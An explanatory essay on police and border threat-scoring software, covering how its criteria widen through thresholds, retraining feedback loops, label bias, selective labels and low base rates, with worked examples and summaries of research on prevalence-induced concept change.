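# Can Security Analytics Come to Decide for Themselves Who Counts as Dangerous?

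## How a threat score is built and where its criteria can change

Threat scoring uses software to rank people by the danger they might pose. Police forces use it to choose whom to visit, border agencies to choose whom to search, and immigration authorities to choose whom to watch more closely. Intelligence agencies also appear to use AI to pick out targets, though almost entirely in secret, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026). Police have concentrated on particular people for centuries, as the sociologist Sarah Brayne remarked at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), but software now turns predictions about them into numbers.

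The threat score is that number, or sometimes a grade. Its criteria are everything that determines who gets flagged: the outcome the system predicts, the data it uses, the weight it gives each item, the cut-off, and the population it scans. Criteria expansion is any change that makes more people, or more kinds of conduct, count as dangerous.

Critics of these systems worry that the criteria could keep widening until no person decides who counts as dangerous. Officials can widen the criteria by lowering a cut-off or buying another database, and software can widen them by recalculating its weights from new data. The difference matters because a statute or an oversight board can restrain an official but does little about a recalculation that nobody noticed.

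### Owen's score

Owen Pratt is a fictional 23-year-old with two arrests, one for a fight and one for shoplifting. His city's police department has scoring software, which starts by collecting data about him. Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme that ended after a critical audit, drew on arrest reports, traffic citations and the cards officers fill in after stopping someone. In Pasco County, Florida, police gave children points for things like school grades and family income, according to *Predictive Policing*, a guide by the digital-rights group EFF. A legislature can widen the criteria at this step by opening new records to the police, and an agency head can do it by signing a contract. A supplier can also add criteria, and police who cannot see the formula will not know. Stanley (2016) complained in *Eight Problems With Police “Threat Scores”* that Intrado kept secret the methods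 behind Beware, a scoring product it sold to police.

Someone must then choose the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Durham Constabulary in England used a model called HART to sort people in custody into high, moderate and low risk. High risk meant a new serious offence within two years, and the slides *Forecasting General Offending in Durham* list the offences that counted: murder, attempted murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, any sexual offence and any firearm offence. If Durham had added burglary to that list, more people would have been rated high risk without behaving any differently. Chicago's later model predicted whether a person would shoot someone or be shot, so a single grade covered both likely victims and likely shooters. An analyst or an agency head makes these choices, unless someone has built the software to make them.

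Training comes next. The software goes through past cases whose outcomes the department already knows and finds the weights that best reproduce them. Suppose that for Owen's city it arrives at this:

x = −3 + 0.8 × (arrests) + 0.1 × (police contacts)

predicted risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Owen has two arrests and five recorded contacts with police, so x is −0.9 and his predicted risk is 29%. The department has set its threshold, the score above which the system flags a person, at 25%, so the system flags Owen.

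The threshold is the easiest criterion to change. An analyst can lower it from 25% to 20% in a settings menu, and everyone who scored between the two becomes a person of interest. Some departments instead rank people and work down from the top, which makes the threshold depend on staffing. A force that can visit 200 people will visit the 200 highest-ranked, no matter how peaceful the city has become.

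An officer now stops Owen, finds nothing, and fills in a card. The stop raises his number of contacts from five to six and his predicted risk to 31%, although the formula is still the one the department approved.

At the end of the quarter the department retrains the model on the new records. Officers have been watching flagged people closely and so have caught more of their offences. This makes police contact look like a better predictor of arrest than before, and its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.15. Owen's risk is now 38%. His neighbour has one arrest and eight contacts. The new weights raise her risk from 20% to 27%, and the system flags her for the first time although she has done nothing new. No official decided that she should be flagged, although one chose the date of the retraining. The software has expanded the criteria through a feedback loop in which the system's flags produce the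 data that later raise the same scores.

A self-learning system, one that changes its own weights or rules while in use, would make the same adjustment after every stop. Scheduled retraining leaves a point at which someone could compare the old list with the new one and ask why the neighbour is on it. Continuous updating has no such point unless the designers add one.

### The same score, put to another use

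The use of a score can also change while its criteria stay the same. Suppose the city built Owen's score to choose whom to visit and a year later shows it to every patrol officer who runs his name. Scott Mourtgos, a police officer and researcher who spoke at the workshop, pointed out that officers who see a high score before an encounter may take extra precautions, and may also be quicker to use force. Using a system for purposes beyond the one it was approved for is usually called function creep. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step can be so small that nobody goes back to the original approval.

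Stanley predicted in 2016 that such scores would use more data, serve more purposes, and extend from single emergency calls to whole populations. An essay from the AI Now Institute goes further and argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems, because the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. That may be too sweeping, since Chicago's first list of high-risk people stayed unchanged throughout the programme, but it is still the safer working assumption for anyone writing an approval.

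### Why an arrest is a poor stand-in for danger

Owen's model predicts arrest because arrests are what police departments have on file. An arrest usually requires an offence, but it also requires someone to notice or report the offence and an officer to act on it. How often that happens varies widely by offence and place. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines violent offences known to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, limited to incidents with one offender and one victim. Averaged across the states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. In Tennessee, they made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults in and around Nashville but 26% in Memphis. Some of the variation may come from agencies that do not report unsolved incidents. Even so, a model trained on Tennessee's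 arrests would score a Memphis assailant as about half as dangerous as a Nashville one, and a model trained on arrests anywhere will tend to underestimate the danger posed by rapists.

The distortion runs in different directions for different offences, so a single correction factor will not fix it. In these data, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders for robbery and assault, largely because arrest rates were low in the jurisdictions where most of the Black offenders were. For drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest.

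Statisticians call the gap between the recorded outcome and the real one label bias, and it means that adding criteria can make a threat score less accurate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, ask whether more data always improves a risk model. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build the same record there. That person is therefore less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but makes its scores a worse guide to who will offend.

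More generally, let Y be real offending, Y′ recorded arrest, Z the extra item of data and X everything already in the model. If, with X held fixed, Z correlates with Y in one direction and with Y′ in the other, then leaving Z out gives predictions of Y that are at least as good (the proof assumes a prediction linear in Z). When arrests differ from offending only by random noise, this problem disappears and more data helps.

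Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on 25,918 felony arrests from one large US county. They had to simulate the offending because nobody observes it, so their result shows what would follow under various assumptions about neighbourhood and crime, not which assumption is true. Still, it follows that a department that tests its model against arrests will see the test score improve each time it adds a data source, even if that source makes the model worse at finding dangerous people, which gives the department a reason to keep adding sources.

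Police contact is a weaker stand-in still, because a contact needs no offence at all, only an officer's decision to stop someone.

### Four kinds of system, and how much of each is on paper

The simplest threat score is a points system. Operation LASER gave a person five points each for a violent crime on their record, known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. When the list came out too long to be useful, the department added one point for every police contact. The criteria are short enough to fit on an index card, so anyone who reads them can see what changed, including the odd result that staff who wanted a more usable list had made being stopped by police a sign of danger. Some specialists doubt that adding up points is prediction, but Brayne classifies it as prediction.

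In a trained statistical model, people set the label, the inputs and the threshold, and the software works out the weights. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has used one since 2019 on people it supervises outside detention. DHS's inventory entry *Hurricane Score* describes a model that ICE trained on closed cases to estimate, from 1 to 5, how likely a person is to abscond. The inputs include the person's number of violations, as Fortune (2024) reported from a DHS letter. A regression of this sort has a modest number of weights, which an analyst can print out. HART, by contrast, took in 34 variables, according to Babuta's *Innocent Until Predicted Guilty?*. UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* reports that it ran them through 509 decision trees with about 4.2 million decision points. All of those points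 are stored in a file, but no officer could tell from reading them why HART rated Owen high rather than moderate.

Anomaly detection works without labels. The software learns what is usual and flags whatever is not. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol program that uses licence-plate records to mark vehicles as suspicious because of their driving patterns, and a DHS programme that does something similar with financial activity. An analyst can specify which data such a system uses and how rare a pattern must be, but nobody specifies which conduct is suspicious, because that depends on what everyone else is doing. If a bridge closes and half the county takes a strange route home, the boundary between usual and suspicious driving moves without anyone changing the rule. A rule that flags the rarest 1% of journeys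 will also always flag some, even when there are no smugglers on the road.

Language-model agents, the newest kind, would read a person's file and write an assessment in prose. Some of their criteria are in the agency's plain-English instructions, which makes them look easier to inspect than HART. The rest are in the model's weights, which the supplier sets and can replace, so a new version of the model could grade the same file differently even if the agency's instructions stayed the same. The DHS tools closest to this do something narrower. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* covers a Palantir product, in use since May 2025, in which a language model summarises tips from the public and recommends a category for each. The model can still miscategorise a tip, but it can choose only from a list of categories that ICE fixed in advance. Nobody trained it further on agency data.

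A system's complexity does not determine whether it changes itself. Chicago produced its first list with a regression model and then never updated it, while LASER used arithmetic simple enough to fit on an index card and moved people up the ranking every time an officer stopped them. Criteria can also be written down without being published, as the cases of Beware's customers and the intelligence agencies both show.

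### A test for autonomy

A fully autonomous threat system would change its own criteria, trigger action against the people it flags, and treat the results of that action as confirmation, without a person deciding any of the three. A person decides, as the word is used here, when they have the authority to refuse and see the particular change, action or result before it takes effect. Having approved the purchase of the software years earlier is not enough. It is less clear whether a reviewer who agrees with the machine nearly every time is deciding, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

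A system can easily meet some of the conditions without the others because different people usually run the different parts. Analysts maintain the model, commanders send the officers, and record keepers decide what counts as a result. LASER came close to meeting the confirmation condition, since a stop raised the score that had prompted it, but people had written that rule and officers had broad discretion over how they used the list. ELITE, a Palantir tool that maps possible deportation targets for ICE, bears mainly on the action condition. Laperruque reports that an ICE officer testified that a raid in Oregon rested on an "ELITE lead" but did not know what data lay behind it. An officer still chose to go, and the testimony does not show the tool changing its own criteria. A self-learning program that only reorders an analyst's reading pile would change its criteria but meet none of the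 other conditions.

On paper, the Hurricane Score meets none of the conditions. Officers weigh it among other factors, and DHS does not describe any updating while it is in use. However, the entry also says that people with a score cannot appeal, which bears on confirmation. Appeals are one of the few ways a wrong flag gets recorded as wrong, so without them the data for the next model will be missing some of the system's mistakes.

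A system that does not meet the full test can still do harm. Under LASER, police went after people for years with humans in charge of nearly every step. The test separates problems that need different remedies: human approval of each new version of a model, a reviewer with the time and authority to say no, and outcome data that the flags did not generate. The test also has to cover combinations of systems. A supplier's self-updating model, a dispatch rule that sends a car to every flag, and a records system that logs each stop as a contact could together satisfy all three conditions, even though no single office had bought an autonomous threat system.

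## Mathematical models of scores that feed on their own results

In Owen's city, a stop raised the score that had led to it. One round of this is easy to work out by hand, but a police force repeats it thousands of times, and the eventual result depends on details that are hard to guess. Mathematicians model such processes as draws from an urn of coloured balls, in which drawing a colour makes that colour more common.

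### Patrols that follow their own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses such an urn to model software that decides where to send patrols. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every incident recorded in A and a black ball for every incident recorded in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The aim is for an area with 60% of the crime to get 60% of the patrols.

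The assumptions are generous to the police. The officer is unprejudiced and goes to whichever area is drawn, the file contains only counts, and an officer who visits an area discovers crime there at the true rate. The only flaw is that the file gains no counts from an area on days when the officer is elsewhere.

Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. Over time, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value that has nothing to do with crime. If the urn starts with n red and m black balls, the final share is a draw from the Beta(n, m) distribution. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 30 black, the split will probably settle near two to one, so an old imbalance in the records becomes a permanent imbalance in patrols.

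Now suppose that a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

0.11 × n_B / (0.10 × n_A + 0.11 × n_B)

When B has half the balls, this comes to 52.4%, and when B has 60% of them, it comes to 62.3%. B's share of new balls is always slightly higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer ends up going only to B, whatever the starting counts, and this holds whether the gap is one percentage point or fifty.

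That end can take a very long time to reach, however. If the two areas start with files of equal size, the same arithmetic implies that B's file must grow roughly 86-fold before B draws even 60% of the patrols. A city with crime rates this close would probably never see the lock-in. It comes much sooner when the gap is wider and old records expire, because each new record shifts the balance more when there are fewer of them. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 incidents on file and estimated drug-use incidents of 3.69 and 2.82 a day. Each record had a 1% chance of being removed after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days the patrols converged on the busier area, which should have had 56.7% of them.

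Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people phone the police from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Let w_d be the weight of discovered crimes in the file and w_r the weight of reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. If both kinds of record track the true rates λ_A and λ_B, A's long-run share of patrols, x, solves

w_d(λ_B − λ_A)x² + [w_d(λ_A − λ_B) − w_r(λ_A + λ_B)]x + w_r λ_A = 0

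With rates of 10% and 11% again, B should get 52.4% of the patrols. It gets 53.6% if reported and discovered crimes count equally, 62% if discovered crimes make up 90% of the weight, and 91% if they make up 99%. Reports never remove the distortion completely, but it may be too small to worry about for a crime like burglary, which victims usually report. It should be much worse for drug offences, which police mostly have to find themselves. Threat scores that count stops and police contacts are close to the most distorted end of this range, since only the police can generate a stop.

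Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding some records. If police go to A 90% of the time, the department would discard 90% of the incidents that officers discover there, and 10% of those they discover in B. The two areas then contribute records in proportion to their crime. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. The correction does not require changing the software, so a department could apply it to a product whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

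Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, in that each crime temporarily raises the expected rate of further crimes in the same place. In 300 simulated years, the unmodified program's predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right split. With filtered records, the predictions fluctuated around the right split. The correction needs a log of how often the software sent officers to each place, and it may fail if discovery or reporting does not track true crime, which Ensign and colleagues say is often the case.

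### From districts to people

Ray and Tom behave alike, but Ray starts with 5 points on a police threat score and Tom with 10, perhaps because Tom grew up on a street with more patrols. The police divide thirty contacts between them in proportion to their current scores and add a point for each contact, as the Los Angeles programme LASER did. Tom has two-thirds of the points, so he can expect two-thirds of the contacts, and his expected share stays the same as new points are added. The expected final scores are 15 for Ray and 30 for Tom. The gap between them has grown from 5 points to 15, and the thirty new entries on file seem to support the original ranking.

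The example assumes that every contact adds a point whatever the officer finds, that points never expire, that nothing else changes the scores and that neither man reacts to the attention. Its scores are averages, so in any one run Ray's score will typically be about four points above or below 15. If the process went on for ever, he would have roughly a 9% chance of ending up ahead of Tom.

On average, Tom's score stays twice Ray's, so the loop preserves the original error without enlarging it in relative terms. But both scores rise, which matters if the threshold is fixed. If the system flags people as dangerous at 12 points, it flags neither man at the start and can be expected to flag both by the end, even though nobody has changed the rule. If the police instead always contact the person with the highest score, Tom gets all thirty contacts and finishes on 40 points, while Ray stays on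 5.

Counting only the contacts that uncover an offence would slow this down but not fix it. Tom would still come under scrutiny twice as often as Ray, so he would collect points twice as fast for the same behaviour. The fix for districts should also work for people. While Tom is twice as likely as Ray to get a contact, each contact with him should count for half as much. A later paper, *Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018), covers predictions about people as well as patrols and gives algorithms with provable guarantees for both.

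Courts score some people repeatedly, at bail, at sentencing and at parole meetings. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, models this with an urn for each person. Everyone begins with a 50% chance of a high-risk classification, and each classification then shifts the chance of the next one. Laufer intends this to cover effects on people's lives as well as entries in a file. A curfew can cause a parolee to lose a job, for instance, which can make an offence more likely, so a score may become accurate because somebody acted on it.

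How far people drift apart depends on how strongly each classification affects later ones. If one high-risk classification raises the chance of another from 50% to only 52%, about two-thirds of people end up within 11 percentage points of where they started. If it raises the chance to 92%, about four-fifths eventually have a chance below 10% or above 90%, although everyone started out identical. Laufer describes the results as purely theoretical, and no one knows which case is closer to a real court system. The usual validation study scores a group of people once and counts re-arrests over the next year or two, so a tool could pass it and still push people apart over ten assessments.

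### The people nobody checks

The police find out whether someone is carrying a weapon only if an officer searches them. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper of that name by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. The paper's example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. If the officer had refused an applicant whom the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. Threat scoring has the same problem in reverse. When a new model drops names from the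 old list, the change is fairly easy to check because the police have already looked into those people, but names it adds are hard to check because nobody has. Criteria expansion is therefore the kind of change that is hardest to test with existing records.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show, as D'Amour explains, that a randomised trial in which only some officials receive AI advice can measure exactly how much the advice improves or worsens their decisions. The trial gives only a range for how well the same system would decide alone. In the simplest case, the width of that range depends on how often the system would produce an observable outcome where the officials did not. Evidence that a tool helps officers therefore does not show how well it would decide without them. The method also assumes that a person's outcome depends on the decision and not on how someone reached it, which is doubtful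 if officers who have seen a high score behave differently once they arrive.

Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples assume that every type of person has some chance of appearing in the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable here. If every officer agrees that elderly women are not worth searching, the data will contain no searches of elderly women. Reweighting cannot supply the missing cases, so a model trained on the data has to extrapolate.

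Retraining can then go badly wrong even if the population never changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example that can easily be adapted to a border post. Suppose that every traveller has something undeclared in their luggage, and that 10% arrive by bus and 90% by train. The model has a single weight, which raises the score of bus passengers and lowers that of train passengers by the same amount. At first, bus passengers score very slightly higher, so officers search only them and find something every time. Retraining on those searches pushes the weight as far towards the buses as the model's settings permit. The correct weight is zero, because both groups are equally likely to have something undeclared, so the model ends up with the largest error its range allows.

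Their remedy is to keep the unchecked people in the training data and assume that the model's errors on them are nearly as bad as they could be, within limits the agency can defend. The result provably stays within a certain distance of the right answer, and that distance shrinks as the agency checks more people or narrows the limits. In a simulated lending market, this method performed almost as well as a model that had seen every outcome. The guarantee is of little use, however, if the agency knows nothing about what share of the unchecked people are dangerous.

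### Three hundred days in Baltimore

Urn models leave out nearly everything about a real city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) adds some of that detail by using crime records from Baltimore. It compares PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which smooth past crimes into areas of high and low density, using either a month or a year of records. The simulation ran for 300 days from January 2019 in eight settings: 40 or 400 officers, with or without crimes reported by residents, and with either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each day the method under test determined where officers went, each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and the detected crimes went into the next day's data.

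In Baltimore, PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence relative to crime in six, although much of the debate about predictive policing assumes that the newer software is worse than the older maps. But PredPol's distribution of police across neighbourhoods grew more unequal over time in all eight settings, while that of the map with a year of records did so in only three. By the last day, that map was the most accurate method in six settings. A city that ran a short trial might therefore choose the system that would serve it worse later.

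The direction of the bias was also unexpected. When trained on aggravated assaults, PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, as earlier work on Oakland would suggest. But it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when trained on all crimes, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. A person chooses which crimes to count, and that choice could reverse the direction of the loop. The amplification also varied, whereas in the urn it is constant. It sometimes subsided when reported crime shifted to a new part of the city, and Semsar and colleagues expect it to resume once the patrols have caught up.

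These findings deserve some weight, but the eight settings are not independent confirmations because they share one city and one set of records. The simulation treats the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and leaves out any deterrent effect of the patrols. Leaving out deterrence could matter a great deal, since it is the main reason for sending patrols.

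These models show that honest officers and accurate records are not enough to prevent a feedback loop. Avoiding AI is not enough either, because the hot-spot maps had a loop too. A police force can also use the models to identify which details to worry about, such as the proportion of its data that comes from its own patrols. But the models cannot establish that a feedback loop made any actual list grow, because officials may have lowered the threshold or crime may have risen. Distinguishing these causes requires records from the system itself, such as the scores that each successive version of the software gives to one fixed group of people. The models also assume that officers go wherever the software sends them and that nobody can cancel the contract.

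### What a flag is worth when danger is rare

A threat score can be wrong about most of the people it flags without any feedback at all. This depends on the base rate, the share of the scanned population that is in fact dangerous in the sense predicted. Write π for the base rate. The likelihood ratio, LR, is how many times more often the system flags a dangerous person than a harmless one. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people for whom the flag is correct. The three are related by

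PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

Suppose an agency scans a million people, of whom 100 are dangerous. The software catches 90% of the dangerous people and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 90. It correctly flags 90 people and wrongly flags 9,999 (1% of the remaining 999,900), so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%.

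Rarity also undermines the obvious remedy for selective labels, which is to check some unflagged people at random. Ten dangerous people remain among the 989,911 the software did not flag. If the agency investigated 10,000 of those at random, at considerable cost and with no grounds for suspecting any of them, it would have about a 10% chance of finding even one dangerous person. Random checks can work for common outcomes like undeclared goods, but with something as rare as terrorism the agency would learn almost nothing about whom it had missed.

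### When flags become labels

If the agency's database records every flag as a confirmed case, it will list 10,089 dangerous people instead of 100, making danger seem about a hundred times more common than it is. An analyst who tests the software against this database will get a perfect result, because the test compares the software with its own output. The ten dangerous people the software missed will be recorded as harmless.

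If the next retraining reproduces the file, the list stays at 10,089. If it keeps the old flags and also falsely flags 1% of the harmless people not yet on the list, the total nearly doubles to about 20,000. After ten rounds of this, nearly 105,000 harmless people carry a flag, while the population still contains only 100 dangerous people. The only human decision was to store flags and findings in the same column, and no official widened the definition of danger.

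Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, ran a version of this on records from about 31,000 intensive-care stays. Their model predicted which patients would die within 48 hours. They assumed that after a false alarm doctors would switch the patient to palliative care, the patient would die, and the prediction would look correct in the record. When they retrained the model every year on such records, it got worse at predicting deaths that would have happened anyway. Such a model can still look stable or even improved when its owners test it against the recorded outcomes. In the same group's earlier simulation, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), the false-alarm rate grew uncontrollably with the number of updates.

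With a false-alarm rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple regression because they had enough capacity to memorise the wrong labels. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the designers kept all the old data, but considerably more if they trained only on a recent window. The crudest remedy, which was to exclude from the next round of training everyone the model had flagged, worked best on the hospital data. Methods meant to pick out individual wrong labels worked poorly, and on a set of credit records they did no better than chance.

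Adam and colleagues compared human review with a higher threshold as ways to halve the number of false alarms that reached the records. The reviewers overruled half of the false alarms at random. The model lasted longer with human review, even though the reviewers had no skill at telling which alarms were false. A higher threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas random correction also removes some confident ones.

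In some of these loops, bias stays within limits. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models that retrain on data containing their own past outputs, and derives upper limits on how far a bias can grow if the models stay consistently calibrated, meaning roughly that their outputs keep the proportions of the data they learned from. Ray and Tom are a simple case. When the police allocated contacts in exact proportion to the scores, the original error persisted but did not grow in relative terms. The error grew with every contact once the police always chose the man with the higher score.

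### How accurate a score would need to be

The million-person scan assumed a likelihood ratio of 90, which appears to be far higher than that of any violence-prediction tool in current use. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the published range at about 2 to 6. The paper concerns pretrial detention in the United States, where typically 2% to 5% of released defendants are re-arrested for a violent felony before trial. The table gives the likelihood ratios that the formula requires at various base rates, with the million-person scan in the last row.

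| Base rate | Ratio needed for half the flags to be right | Ratio needed for 90% to be right | Share of flags right at a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 31% |
| 5% | 19 | 171 | 17% |
| 3% | 32 | 291 | 11% |
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 89,991 | 0.04% |

At a base rate of 3% and a ratio of 4, a court would detain nine flagged people for each violent offence it prevented, even if detention always prevented the offence. In the million-person scan, a tool with the same ratio that caught 90 dangerous people would wrongly flag about 225,000 others.

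Pollanen also calculated the ratio for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and got 4.3 from the records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Under a broad definition of violent reoffending, 17.3% of the defendants reoffended and 47% of the high-risk flags were correct. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3%, 12% of the flags would be correct. These figures come from a single old dataset, but a review of 19 risk instruments found that they had a similarly modest ability to rank people by risk.

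Suppliers sometimes offer to recalibrate a disappointing tool, which means rescaling its scores so that a predicted 10% corresponds to one case in ten. This makes the predicted probabilities more accurate, but not the flags. Rescaling leaves everyone in the same order, so the same people are above the matching new threshold and the likelihood ratio does not change. Raising the threshold can improve the ratio, but with tools this weak the agency would have to raise it so far that it missed most of the dangerous people. To improve the ratio without missing them, it needs better information. Pollanen worries that agencies will take this as a reason to collect more data about everybody, and opposes their doing so. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also showed that more data can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of offending worse.

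The re-arrest rate among released defendants probably understates the real base rate, because judges detain the most dangerous ones. This objection does not change the conclusion, since a true rate of 6% instead of 3% would lower the required ratio only from 32 to about 16, still far higher than the tools can achieve. A better objection is that some uses do not require half the flags to be right. An 11% chance of violence is a poor reason to jail somebody, but it might be a good reason to offer them a social worker. Pollanen accepts this and limits the argument to decisions that take away someone's liberty. However, a score adopted for the mild use can later be used for the severe one with no change in its accuracy.

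Pollanen's last result concerns groups that the police watch more closely. Suppose two groups contain the same proportion of dangerous people, and a tool flags anyone with enough marks on their record, such as arrests or missed court dates. Dangerous people collect marks at the same rate in both groups, but harmless people collect more in the heavily policed group because officers stop them more often. The theorem also assumes that the marks are independent and that the threshold rises in step with the number of marks the tool counts. The false-alarm rate is then higher in the heavily policed group, and the ratio between the two groups' rates grows exponentially as the tool counts more kinds of mark. At every threshold, a flag is less likely to be right for someone from that group.

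In a worked example with ten kinds of mark, this time moderately correlated, a harmless person has a 15% chance of having any given mark in the lightly policed group and a 35% chance in the heavily policed one. The tool catches 62.4% of the dangerous people in each group. If 3% of each group is dangerous, 64% of the flags are right in the lightly policed group and 11% in the heavily policed one. The most doubtful assumption is that dangerous people collect marks equally fast in both groups, since heavy policing should catch more of their offences too. When Pollanen relaxes this assumption by about 10%, the gap between the groups shrinks from roughly sixfold to fivefold.

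The COMPAS records fit the pattern. Black defendants had, on average, 1.8 times as many risk factors on file as White defendants, and their false-alarm rate for violence was 2.9 times as high. This does not prove that policing caused the difference, and the outcome measured is re-arrest, which itself depends on where the police look.

Pollanen's model describes a single point in time and leaves feedback for later work, but it connects to the urn. Every fruitless stop that is recorded as a mark against someone moves harmless people from the 15% case towards the 35% case. As this happens, the list gets longer and a name on it becomes weaker evidence that the person is dangerous.

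## Experiments on how people and AI models shift the boundary of a category

The harmless people Pollanen describes accumulate marks until a tool flags them. A list of flagged people can also grow while every file stays the same, if the person or AI model reading the files starts to count milder cases as dangerous. Psychologists have studied this shift in people, and researchers have begun to look for it in AI models. Their experiments used dots, faces, comments and computer code, so applying the results to threat files requires some care.

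### Rare dots and rare threats

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share of dots from the blue end was 50% in the first 200, fell to 40%, 28% and then 16% over the next three sets of 50, and was 6% in the last 650. By the end, the second group called dots blue that it had judged not blue at the start. The first group's judgements hardly changed.

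The same thing happened with threats. Another 48 students judged 800 computer-generated faces, and the share from the threatening end of the range fell from 50% to 6% in the same steps. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students began to reject more of the borderline ones. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for it.

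When examples of a category become rarer, people widen the category. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. The effect also works in reverse. When blue dots became more common, students became stricter about what counted as blue.

In the experiments, warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift. A police department worried about the shift would probably send its analysts a similar warning in a memo. A study of 91 students compared two stronger measures. Asking students to judge the same dot the same way each time did not help, and the measured shift was about a quarter larger than with no request. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students made the shift about 30% smaller than with no request, but did not remove it. The prize was small and most students could not expect to win it, so a stronger incentive might do more.

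### Replications and failures

The seven original studies used 342 Harvard students in total. Later results are more mixed. Devine and colleagues reported in 2022 that young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call ambiguous ones overweight. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, repeated the study in 2024 with 201 women, compared with 419 in the original, and found no significant shift.

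That failure is weak evidence against the effect, because the women saw very few of the bodies they might have reclassified. The bodies most open to reclassification had a body-mass index of roughly 23 to 32. The experiment counted all of these as overweight, and it reduced overweight bodies to 6% of those the women saw.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, review other evidence that the effect is not universal. It did not appear in some judgements of men's bodies, for example, which they think may reflect social expectations about men and women. In a 2022 follow-up they describe, Levari added more extreme examples of the category that was becoming rare, and the shift shrank or disappeared. People seem to judge each case against the range of cases they have seen recently. If so, an analyst who still reads about an occasional bomb plot might keep a steadier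 idea of danger than one who has seen nothing worse than an angry letter this month.

### What feedback does

Simulated airport baggage checks seem to contradict these findings, because people miss more guns and knives when weapons are rare, as if their idea of a weapon had narrowed. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the difference depended on whether people found out if their answers were right.

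The analysis of the first experiment included 51 people, who judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. In each round, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. Without feedback, people widened the category of blue, as in the Harvard experiments. With feedback, they narrowed it and even said some of the bluest dots were not blue. In a second experiment, 48 people classified rounded and bumpy shapes, and feedback again made them stricter.

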